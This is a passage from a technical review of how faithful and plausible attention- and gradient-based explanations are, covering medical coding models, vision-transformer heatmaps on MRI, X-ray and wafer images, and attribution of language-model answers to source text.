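| Linear models | Professional | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.36% |

Lay people and professional coders both preferred attention, but a company that asked only lay people would have badly overestimated the linear models. Lay people found more than half of those models' snippets useful, while professional coders rejected nine out of ten. Lay people also overrated the attention snippets, but by much less, so an evaluator could not correct their ratings by subtracting the same amount for each method.

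The groups also disagreed about which snippets were good. Of the attention snippets that at least one group called highly informative, both groups agreed on only 39.2%, compared with 7.0% for the linear models. Kim and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the lay annotators' limited medical knowledge. Someone without training can see that a snippet and a code title are both about the heart, but may not know whether the snippet justifies that particular code. There were only two lay annotators, so their individual habits may also account for some of the disagreement.

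Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that people should judge whether an explanation is a plausible rationale. In the AKASA ratings, the answer depended heavily on who was judging. The ratings do not measure faithfulness. A word's weight in a linear model is exactly what that word adds to the score, so the weights were faithful to the linear models, but the coders still found most of those models' snippets irrelevant.

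Professional coders rejected 38% of the attention snippets, even though RAC had done better than human coders in AKASA's own comparison, summarized in *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022). Kim and colleagues concluded that using the system still requires a professional coder's expertise. They did not test whether the snippets made coders faster or more accurate.

### Training attention on evidence that coders marked

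Ratings like AKASA's would have to be repeated for every new explanation method. Cheng and colleagues instead had professional coders mark the evidence once, so that other researchers could compare any method's highlights with it. Their data set, MDACE, covers 302 admissions from MIMIC-III and contains 3,934 marked passages averaging about two tokens each. The coders marked only enough evidence to justify each code. For 52 of the admissions, another team that specialized in billing for doctors' fees marked all the evidence it could find, a total of 5,563 passages.

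Professional coders often mark different words as evidence. Before the main work, the two coders on each team independently annotated the same three records. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.53 for hospital billing and 0.24 for doctors' fees. It rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after they discussed their differences. They disagreed at first partly because they had marked the same fact in different places. A method that highlights a valid second mention of a disease can score lower for the same reason.

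The codes the models learn from are also uncertain. The MDACE coders confirmed only 45% of the hospital billing codes recorded in MIMIC-III. Cheng and colleagues suggested that changes in coding guidelines could explain part of the discrepancy. More than 37% of the admissions also lacked the operative notes needed for procedure codes.

With marked evidence available, Cheng and colleagues could train attention weights to fall on it. They added a term to the training loss:

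loss = code loss + λ × KL divergence between attention and marked evidence

The first part of the training loss penalizes wrong codes, and the second penalizes attention weights that differ from the evidence the coders marked. This loss was tested on EffectiveCAN, a convolutional network with per-label attention, using 181 annotated admissions. The overlap between the tokens the model highlighted and those the coders marked rose from an F1 of 36.2% to 43.0%, while the accuracy of the codes hardly changed. In a sample of 50 outputs, the model highlighted exactly the marked evidence in 30 of the 33 cases where it was a single token, but in only 3 of the 17 where it was longer. For example, it highlighted only "peptic" in "peptic ulcer disease".

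### Combining attention with gradients

Most earlier studies of medical coding had used attention weights as explanations without comparing them with other methods. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, made that comparison on MDACE. Their model was a transformer with a per-label attention layer at the end. They noticed that attention and gradient-based methods often disagreed, but seldom made the same mistakes, so they multiplied the two. Their method, AttInGrad, gives token n this score for code j:

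score = Aⱼₙ × ‖Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ‖

Aⱼₙ is the attention weight on token n for code j, Xₙ is the token's input vector, and ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ is the gradient of the model's output for the code with respect to that vector. The method multiplies the input vector and the gradient element by element and takes the length of the result. The gradient traces the output back to the original token, which an attention weight in the last layer does not.

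Suppose a full stop has an attention weight of 0.40 and an input-times-gradient length of 0.1. "Endocarditis" has 0.30 and 0.8, and "aspirin" has 0.02 and 0.9. The full stop ranks highest by attention alone, and "aspirin" ranks highest by input-times-gradient length alone. AttInGrad multiplies the two values, giving 0.04, 0.24 and 0.018, so "endocarditis" ranks highest.

Edin and colleagues measured plausibility by overlap with the coders' evidence and faithfulness by two masking tests. They defined comprehensiveness as the relative fall in the model's output after masking the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency as the fall after masking low-ranked ones. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

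| Method | Overlap (F1) | Codes with no highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6% | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Attention trained on marked evidence | 42.2% | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

AttInGrad did better than plain attention on all four measures. Its highlights overlapped with coders' evidence as much as those from attention trained on that evidence, and it left far fewer codes without a highlight. Input times gradient still had the best sufficiency. Attention rollout was almost useless for finding the coders' evidence.

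Training on marked evidence improved plausibility much more than faithfulness. Comprehensiveness barely changed, and sufficiency got worse. Edin and colleagues suspected that this training mainly corrects the attention weights and does little to change which words the model relies on. If the model had learned to use better evidence, gradient-based explanations should also have improved, but they overlapped with the marked evidence about as much with this training as without it. A hospital that buys a system trained this way may therefore get highlights that look more convincing but are no better at showing which words the model relies on.

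Edin and colleagues also tried to make the model itself rely on fewer irrelevant words. One approach, token masking, fine-tunes the model to give the same predictions when about 90% of the input is masked. Combined with AttInGrad, it gave an overlap of 41.9% and a sufficiency of 0.18, but they could not establish that the model used fewer words.

Like plain attention, AttInGrad produces unsigned scores, so it cannot show that a phrase counted against a code. The evaluation also covered only one model design and 61 discharge summaries from one hospital.

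### Why punctuation gets highlighted

A heatmap may highlight a comma or the word "and" as evidence for a serious disease. Tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the MDACE test notes but 5.8% of the evidence that coders marked. Edin and colleagues found that attention often ranked such tokens highly, and that its overlap with the coders' evidence was lowest in the training runs where it did so most. This also made attention unstable. Its F1 had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across the ten runs, compared with 1.2 for input times gradient.

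Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised the overlap for attention from 36.5% to 40.2%. AttInGrad remained slightly ahead, at 42.4% after the same correction. A hospital that already displays attention weights can therefore get much of AttInGrad's improvement in plausibility by filtering out punctuation.

However, filtering may hide positions that the model actually uses. In BERT, the vectors for separator tokens are short enough to largely cancel the attention weights on them. But Edin and colleagues suspected that a coding model stores information from the surrounding text at punctuation marks, where the last attention layer reads it. Training doesn't reward the model for storing information at any particular position, so the position can change from one training run to the next.

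Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, looked for such stored information using dictionary learning. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each token's vector x as a sum of a few reusable parts:

x ≈ f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₘhₘ

Each h is a fixed direction, and most of the strengths f are zero for any one token. To find out what a direction represents, the researchers collected the tokens that activate it most strongly and the codes whose probabilities fall most when they remove it. In one note, attention highlighted "and" as evidence for a postoperative wound infection. The vector at that position contained a component associated with wounds that fail to heal, so it carried relevant information that a reader could not see from the word itself.

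Wu and colleagues then tested stop words, such as "and", that attention had ranked highly for a code. In 91% of cases, the code was among the ten most closely linked to one of the word's active components. The test is lenient, since random directions passed it in 37% of cases and the model's own unaltered dimensions in 61%.

The components were also hard for people to interpret. A physician and a medical scientist in training saw four words that activated a component and one unrelated word, and tried to pick out the unrelated one. They succeeded for 49% of the components from the main method and 56% from a variant, compared with 44% for random directions. Dictionary learning can help an engineer investigate why a model highlighted a word like "and", but a medical coder still can't cite that word as evidence to justify a bill.

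### The cost of long notes

Per-label attention needs only one weight per token for each code. In a transformer, the layers that process the note take the most computation because every token attends to every other. RAC accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so each of its four layers has about 16.8 million attention weights at that length, and doubling the length would quadruple that number.

Researchers often cut off the end of the input to reduce computation. Edin and colleagues kept the first 6,000 tokens, which is enough for nearly all discharge summaries. Complete records are much longer, averaging 19,372 tokens in the hospital-billing part of MDACE. When Cheng and colleagues added physicians' and radiology notes to the input, they kept only 5,000 tokens and warned that this may have discarded more than half of the text and evidence. Explanation methods cannot highlight text that the model did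 not receive. The problem is greater for doctors' fees, where discharge summaries contained only 28.5% of the marked evidence, compared with 87.3% for hospital billing.

Model-agnostic methods are much slower. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per note to run either LIME or the sampling version of SHAP on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, so they could test these methods on only one trained model. Neither method matched the overlap of plain attention on that model. AttInGrad adds only a gradient calculation to the run that produces the attention weights.

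### How close the highlights come to the coders' evidence

F1 scores do not measure how often a highlight will lead a coder to the right place. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) used AttInGrad and the trained models from Edin and colleagues to examine this in 61 test documents, which contained 586 cases of marked evidence. They counted a highlight as an exact match if it was identical to the marked evidence, and used looser categories for highlights that overlapped with the evidence or included extra words nearby.

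The best model, trained on marked evidence, found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. One correct word may be enough for a coder who only needs to know where to look, but an insurer who sees "peptic" without "ulcer disease" can't tell what the code is based on. Beckh and colleagues chose the two models for this comparison by the quality of their explanations, so a hospital that chose its model by coding accuracy might get worse results.

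Some apparent failures were valid evidence from elsewhere in the record. Two team members compared the text of highlights that did not overlap the coders' marked passages with the text of those passages, and found that about half had the same meaning. This is a rough estimate, because the two had only basic medical knowledge and did not consider the context.

Exact matches were often well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". In terms of wording, hypertension is easy to learn because its 133 marked passages used only eight different wordings. A history of smoking is harder, with 19 wordings in 20 passages. The models highlighted diseases and also drugs, such as acyclovir for shingles. A drug can suggest a diagnosis but does not establish it, since doctors may prescribe the drug for something else.

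Beckh and colleagues recommend training on marked evidence when a system needs exact matches, and suggest that the expense of marking it may be unnecessary otherwise. Even the models trained without marked evidence needed some, because Edin and colleagues had used it to set the score above which a token is highlighted. Beckh and colleagues also advise highlighting whole words, since a fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin" may mean nothing to a coder.

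Their most surprising result was that, across all 50 trained models, the fewer words a model highlighted for a code, the more likely it was to have missed that code. The length of the coders' own evidence made little difference. Edin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with attention, which highlighted nothing for 47% of the codes that the standard model missed, compared with 9% of those it found. One possible reason is that when no passage stands out, few tokens score high enough to be highlighted.

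These results concern codes that the model failed to suggest, for which a coder would not normally see highlights. She would see highlights for wrongly suggested codes, but Beckh and colleagues could not evaluate those because MDACE has no marked evidence for them. The results therefore do not show whether a short highlight is a sign that a suggested code is wrong.

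## Heatmaps from a vision transformer reading breast MRI

When attention highlights a comma as evidence for an infection, a coder can see that something is wrong. A heatmap over a scan offers no such clue, because a bright spot on breast tissue can look reasonable however the model used it. A heatmap's appearance is therefore evidence only of its plausibility, but some researchers still use it to defend heatmaps. *An Interpretable Vision Transformer Framework for Automated Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) computes heatmaps from the attention weights of a brain MRI classifier and cites their "clinical coherence": they centre on the tumour in scans that contain one, and on matching landmarks in both halves of the brain in healthy scans.

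### From patches to a heatmap

A vision transformer cuts an image into equal square patches. A common setting is an image of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 × 16, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix and adds information about the patch's position. The resulting vector is the patch's token. The model also adds a class token, which belongs to no part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. Each layer then uses attention to update all 197 tokens. After the last layer, a standard vision transformer computes the class scores from the class token alone, so anything in the image that affects the prediction has to reach that token through attention.

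The simplest heatmap shows last-layer attention, the weights that the class token gives to the 196 patches in the last layer. These weights are averaged over the heads, arranged in the 14 × 14 grid and enlarged to the size of the image. But as with words in a text, the tokens contain information from one another by the last layer, so a large weight on a patch does not necessarily refer to that part of the image.

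Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to follow the information back to the input. For each layer, rollout averages the heads' attention weights into one matrix A, and then averages A with the identity matrix I, which has 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The identity stands for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its old vector. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all layers, with later layers on the left:

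R = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

The class token's row of R, without its first entry, is the heatmap.

A model with two layers and two tokens, the class token and one patch, is enough to show the arithmetic. Each pair of numbers below gives the weight on the class token, then the weight on the patch.

| Token being updated | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
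| Layer 1, class token | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, patch | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Layer 2, patch | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.95 |

The class token's row of the product is

- class token: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725
- patch: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275

In the second line, 0.075 is the part of the patch's layer 1 contribution that remains in the class token after layer 2. The other 0.2 was added in layer 2, when four fifths of the patch's token still came from the patch itself. Last-layer attention alone would give 0.5 and 0.5. The order of multiplication matters, since the reverse order gives 0.68 and 0.32. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) prints the formula with layer 1 on the left, so a programmer who copies it should first check whether the rows or the columns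 of the matrices add up to 1.

Rollout uses only the attention weights. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note that it omits the value and output matrices, the normalization steps and the feed-forward networks. A patch with a large weight and a tiny value vector therefore looks important in every layer, like token A in the three-token example. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and identity, but in a real layer the attention output may be much longer or shorter than the vector it is added to.

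Biccari and colleagues also examined how the product changes as layers accumulate. They proved that when a standard measure of the differences between a rollout matrix's rows is small, every row is close to one common profile. In the example above, the first entries of the two rows differ by 0.7 in layer 1 and by 0.49 in the product. Twelve layers that each had a difference of 0.7 would reduce it to about 0.014. The class token's row would then be almost the same as the patch's row, and the heatmap would show which tokens the layers draw on in general, with very little specific to the class token. Biccari and colleagues observed the rows becoming more similar with depth in transformers that predict age from blood chemistry. They did not test image models, but their theorem applies to any rollout matrix. They use rollout to study how attention spreads information and don't regard it as a faithful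 attribution.

### Adding the class to the map

A transformer computes its attention weights before any class score, so rollout produces the same map of a given MRI slice for "malignant" as for "benign". A radiologist choosing between the two needs to know what favours one over the other. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) compared maps for the predicted class with maps for the runner-up on ordinary photographs. Rollout's class sensitivity was 0.000 in all four sizes of vision transformer they tried. GMAR, which uses gradients to weight each attention head before applying rollout, also scored 0.000 in all four, so using gradients does not guarantee that a map depends on the class.

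Gradient attention rollout, which Barekatain and Glocker trace to code that Jacob Gildenblat published in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and continues like ordinary rollout. Suppose the class token gives patch P a weight of 0.6 and patch Q a weight of 0.4. If the gradients for "malignant" are -0.5 and 1.0, the products are -0.3 and 0.4, so only Q appears on the map. If the gradients for "benign" are 0.8 and -0.3, only P appears. The gradients also bring back some of the information in the value vectors, because attention to a patch affects the score only through the value vector that patch passes on.

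Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, an older design for images. Such a network produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every entry of a feature map and averages these gradients into one weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

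map = ReLU(α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + …)

where F₁ is the first feature map, α₁ is its average gradient and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, researchers arrange the patch tokens of one layer in their original grid and treat each component of the token vectors as a feature map. If two patches have the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the weights for "malignant" are 0.5 and -0.2, the first patch scores 0.8 and the second scores -0.6, which is set to 0. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out that the change from feature maps to tokens matters. Convolution keeps information near its place in the image, whereas attention carries it over long distances.

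The instruction to "use Grad-CAM on a transformer" also leaves open which layer to use, which vectors within it, and whether the gradients come from the patch tokens or the class token. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted these choices in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* and found that a single standard model allows well over 100 different maps of the same image and class. In their example, a photograph of a terrier, some maps concentrated on the dog and others looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer can be nearly blank because the classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens don't affect the score and their gradients are zero.

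Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that explicitly made one. If an author doesn't state these choices, readers can't tell whether the map shown was picked as the most convincing of a hundred.

### Deletion and insertion curves

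Researchers usually test a heatmap's faithfulness by removing patches in many steps, from most to least important, and recording the class probability after each step. This gives a deletion curve. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability falls early, so the area under the curve is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9, is 0.4 with half the patches gone and ends at 0.2. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.475. A worse ranking that still leaves 0.8 at the halfway point gives 0.675. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a larger area is better.

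Unlike a word in a sentence, part of an image can't just be left out, so researchers replace it with black, white or blurred pixels or a piece of another image. The model then responds to the replacement as well as to the loss. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods and found that the field has no common protocol for measuring faithfulness. A study of breast MRI shows that the choice of replacement can determine whether a heatmap appears to work at all.

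### The breast MRI test

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. An MRI scan is a stack of slices. In their model, a vision transformer processes each slice and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction. Last-layer attention and rollout give a separate map for each slice, so the researchers weighted each map by the attention the second transformer gave to that slice.

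The model classified poorly, with an accuracy of 0.57 on the test set, and it detected only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the faithfulness test, because faithfulness concerns what a model does, whether or not its answers are right. The argument is sound, but the same methods might not perform best on a better model.

They removed patches in four ways. The scans were standardized to a mean intensity of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "black" and "white" filled a patch with -10 and 10, both outside the range of the test images. The third way filled the patch with the lowest intensity in the image itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the other tokens from attending to the patch instead of filling it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four class-specific methods and for a random order. Grad-SAM multiplies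 attention weights by gradients without rollout, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
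| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black filling, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. A researcher who ran only this test would conclude that none of the heatmaps was much better than chance. With attention masking, the same method scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512, and the intervals are far apart.

Gradient attention rollout's score barely changed between these two tests. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random order, which did much better with black filling than it should have. A patch ten standard deviations below average is unlike anything in a real scan, and a few of them seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are. An area of 0.355 is close to one third, the average probability a three-class model would give with no information. When removing any patch destroys the prediction, a good ranking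 has no advantage. The results for filling with the lowest intensity support this explanation. That filling is also dark but within the normal range, and it separated Grad-CAM from random order by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking did (0.176).

The filling can also change how the methods rank. Compared with random, HiResCAM did slightly worse with black filling and clearly better with attention masking. Gradient attention rollout did better than Grad-CAM with black filling, worse with white and lowest-intensity filling, and equally well with attention masking. These differences are too small to rank the two methods, since their confidence intervals overlap in every column. A filling adds new content to the image, and its effect may depend on the shape of the heatmap. Deleting the top patches leaves one solid block if the heatmap is compact and many isolated squares if it is scattered,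 and the model may treat these differently.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option and used it for their other experiments. It leaves the remaining pixels unchanged and adds no artificial ones. But it works only on transformers, so it can't be used to compare a transformer's heatmaps with those of a convolutional network. A slice with most of its patches missing may also still be unlike the images the model was trained on.

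A heatmap's appearance was a poor guide to these scores. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion. Of these methods, Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse map, yet it tied for the best deletion score.

They describe their results as consistent with those of Barekatain and Glocker, who compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on blood-cell images and breast ultrasound, using four transformer designs. Barekatain and Glocker concluded that Grad-CAM was better across all four, but their figures are less uniform. On insertion, Grad-CAM was ahead in six of the eight comparisons, level in one and behind in one. On deletion, where lower scores are better, gradient attention rollout beat Grad-CAM for two of the four designs on each data set, and by a wide margin (0.42 to 0.60) with a standard vision transformer on blood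 cells. The two studies support both methods as serious candidates but don't establish which is better.

### Where the gradient methods' lead comes from

With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout also beat plain attention by a wide margin. Poolpol and colleagues suspected the comparison was unfair. A deletion curve tracks the probability of one class as patches are removed. Removing a patch that counts against that class raises the probability, so such patches should be ranked last. Class-specific methods can rank patches this way, but plain attention rollout cannot, because attention weights are never negative.

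To make the comparison fairer, they averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, which removed the class information. The table shows the deletion areas, and a random order again scores 0.512.

| Method | For one class | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
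| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |

Gradient attention rollout dropped to the level of ordinary rollout, and Grad-CAM did worse than either form of plain attention. GMAR's score hardly changed, which fits Jo and colleagues' finding that its maps are almost the same for every class. The exact score is uncertain because Poolpol and colleagues' comparison of fillings lists 0.412 for the same setting. Rollout, which combines the layers, was no better than last-layer attention on this model.

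Much of the gradient methods' lead therefore seems to come from using information about the target class. The size of this effect is less certain because, when Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps, they also replaced the step that discards negative contributions with one that uses absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's decline may partly reflect that change. They don't claim that their averaging is the best way to remove class information.

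Jo and colleagues ran roughly the reverse experiment, adding class information to rollout by multiplying the attention between tokens by their Grad-CAM scores. On ViT-Base, a standard medium-sized model, the deletion area fell from 0.397 to 0.249. On the smallest model it rose slightly, from 0.187 to 0.200, even though the new maps differed more between classes on that model than on any larger one. So a map can depend strongly on the class and still rank the patches badly.

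An explanation of why the model predicted cancer should include class information, so a radiologist who wants one has good reason to prefer a method that uses it. The averaged scores matter more to a researcher comparing how well gradients and attention trace the flow of information, and there is little sign on this data set that gradients do better.

### Wafer maps and product photographs

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a small vision transformer on wafer maps, which are grids showing which chips on a silicon disc are defective. The model sorts the maps into nine classes, such as a ring of defects around the edge. They deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the background value. On 198 test maps, rollout had a deletion area of 0.221. Grad-CAM, applied to the same transformer,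 scored 0.492, no better than deleting pixels in random order, which scored 0.480.

Jia and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that an explanation is generally more faithful when it uses the parts of the model that route information, which in a transformer are the attention matrices. As support, they report that last-layer attention scored 0.367, between Grad-CAM and full rollout. But they applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, where Wall and colleagues found that maps can be nearly blank, and the Grad-CAM map in Jia and colleagues' illustrated example is blank. The order of patches in a blank map is arbitrary, so it should score at the level of chance. The result probably reflects the choice of layer, and Grad-CAM might have done much better on an earlier one.

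Rollout's success also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, rollout's area rose from 0.221 to 0.693. It dropped from first to third among the four combinations of model and method they compared, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM moved into first. Their explanation is that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves traces of it, so the transformer can still recognize the pattern after the most important pixels have supposedly gone. Zero is the more sensible replacement for wafer maps because it turns a defective chip into background, but no single value represents an empty area in a photograph or an MRI scan.

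Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on MVTec, a collection of 5,354 photographs of products such as carpets and transistors, some of them damaged. Of the four combinations, rollout on a vision transformer had the worst deletion area, 0.770, and Grad-CAM on a convolutional network had the best, 0.413. Rollout's good score on wafers therefore did not carry over to MVTec. The result does not show that Grad-CAM would have beaten rollout on the same transformer, because the two methods were run on different models, each trained only once, and the transformer was the least accurate.

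Rollout's maps still overlapped the marked defects the most, scoring 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. An inspector who chose a heatmap method by how well it covered the damage would have picked the one that was worst at predicting what the model would do without the pixels it highlighted.

RISE, a model-agnostic method, also did well on the wafer maps. It runs the model on 4,000 copies of an image with random parts set to zero, and scores each pixel by the model's confidence when that pixel remains. Its deletion area on the wafer transformer was 0.093, less than half of rollout's. The test favours RISE somewhat, because it also sets pixels to zero. On MVTec, RISE beat rollout on the transformer but did much worse than Grad-CAM on the other three models, so it is not a dependable reference either.

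### What radiologists preferred

Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, combined deletion tests with ratings from radiologists. They trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays, and compared Grad-CAM with a form of gradient attention rollout. For the deletion test, they replaced patches with patches from an X-ray on which the model had no confidence in a pneumothorax. This ensures that the probability ends near zero and avoids artificial intensities, but it produces an image that mixes two people's X-rays. The attention-based maps had deletion areas of 0.02 to 0.04 on three data sets, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

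The attention-based maps were also more stable. When Wollek and colleagues compared the maps of different models with the same design, the average similarity was 0.57 for the attention-based maps and 0.12 for the Grad-CAM maps, where 1 means identical. The researchers suggest that the attention-based method is more robust because it combines several layers, while Grad-CAM uses one.

Three radiologists, one with more than ten years' experience and two still in training, looked at 160 X-rays. They first saw each image with the model's prediction, then the same image with a heatmap, and rated whether the map was useful. They found the attention-based maps useful in 47% of ratings and Grad-CAM in 39%. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, the two methods were nearly equal, at 47 and 46 of 90 ratings. The difference came mostly from cases where the model was wrong, in which the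 radiologists found the attention-based maps useful in 41 of 90 ratings and Grad-CAM in 27. With so few readers and images, a difference of 14 ratings is weak evidence at best, and the ratings don't show whether a heatmap improves the diagnosis.

The study also included maps that were drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax and had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. When the model was right, the radiologists called 63% of these maps useful, a higher share than for either real method. They were rating whether a map helped them find the disease, and a correct outline does that better than a heatmap that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

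In some images, part of the model's evidence was a chest tube, which both methods highlighted. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so a model can learn to associate the tube with the diagnosis. A radiologist who sees only the tube highlighted has grounds to reject the prediction. The highlighted tube also gives developers a reason to change the training data, because patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax do not have one.

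## Tracing a language model's answer to its source text

An analyst who asks a language model about a company's annual filing needs a way to check the answer. Suppose she asks for the company's net debt and the model answers "$420 million". If the system also shows the passage the answer is based on, she can check the figure by reading one paragraph instead of 200 pages.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) distinguishes passages that support an answer from passages that influence it. A passage supports an answer if a reader can verify the answer there. It influences the answer if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without it. A passage may support a figure without influencing it if the model learned the figure in training. If the model instead copies last year's figure from the wrong table, that table influences the answer without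 supporting it. Ordinary text search can find supporting passages, but a faithful explanation has to identify the passages that influenced the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure influence with a removal test. If X is everything the model reads and Y is its answer, then

top-k drop = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the k highest-scoring passages)

If the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the whole filing and 0.05 without the top-scoring sentence, the natural log of its probability drops by 2.89. This drop is the comprehensiveness score on a logarithmic scale, which suits long answers because their probabilities are products of many token probabilities and therefore tiny.

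### Why averaging over heads misleads

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which generate one token at a time and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model generates "420", every head in every layer assigns attention weights to the tokens in the filing. The usual shortcut is to average these weights over the heads and highlight the passages that receive the most weight.

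A head's weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head's function. In that case, the head puts most of its weight on an uninformative token, often the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so its vector contains nothing about the rest of the filing. Suppose one head gives the net-debt sentence a weight of 0.90 and the first token 0.05, while three other heads give the sentence 0.02 and the first token 0.80. Averaged over the four heads, the first token gets 0.61 and the sentence gets 0.24, so the heatmap highlights the first token even though one head had correctly picked out the sentence.

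Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the same problem in a real model, Phi-3.5-mini. They asked it for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, and it replied with the distances of all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers, while two heads in other layers attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Averaging works for some models, but users can't tell from the heatmap whether it works for theirs.

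Dropping the first token and the punctuation removes many attention sinks, but the remaining weights are still hard to interpret because, as in BERT, each token's vector mixes in information from other tokens. If a table in the filing begins with "in thousands of dollars", the vectors for the numbers below may already include that unit by the middle layers. Attention to a number then also carries information from the heading, even though the heatmap doesn't highlight the heading. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens helps when the mixing stays within a sentence, but not when it crosses from a heading to a table.

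The practice remains common. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters reads notes written before surgery and grades the patient's health from I (healthy) to V. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model, averaged its final-layer attention weights over all heads, and listed the 30 phrases that received the most attention from the output token. For one patient in class III, these included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

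These phrases are weak evidence of what determined the grade, even though an anesthesiologist would find them convincing. Before training, Chen and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "and" from the discharge notes and turned laboratory values into terms such as "anemia" and "renal impairment". In the resulting text, even an arbitrary highlight would often fall on a clinical term. Some of the top tokens were still administrative or nonspecific. Chen and colleagues first say that the maps confirm the model's focus on relevant conditions, but later call them exploratory and warn against reading them as definitive explanations. The later description is right, because a map of a single case cannot show whether the grade would change if "cirrhosis" were removed.

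### Passing the answer's score back through the model

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the model's answer. It divides the logit, the raw score that the model gives to the token it wrote, among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, and so on down to the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the governing principle as conservation, which means that the neurons' contributions in each layer add up to the logit.

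For a neuron j that computes a weighted sum zⱼ of its inputs xᵢ, the basic rule is

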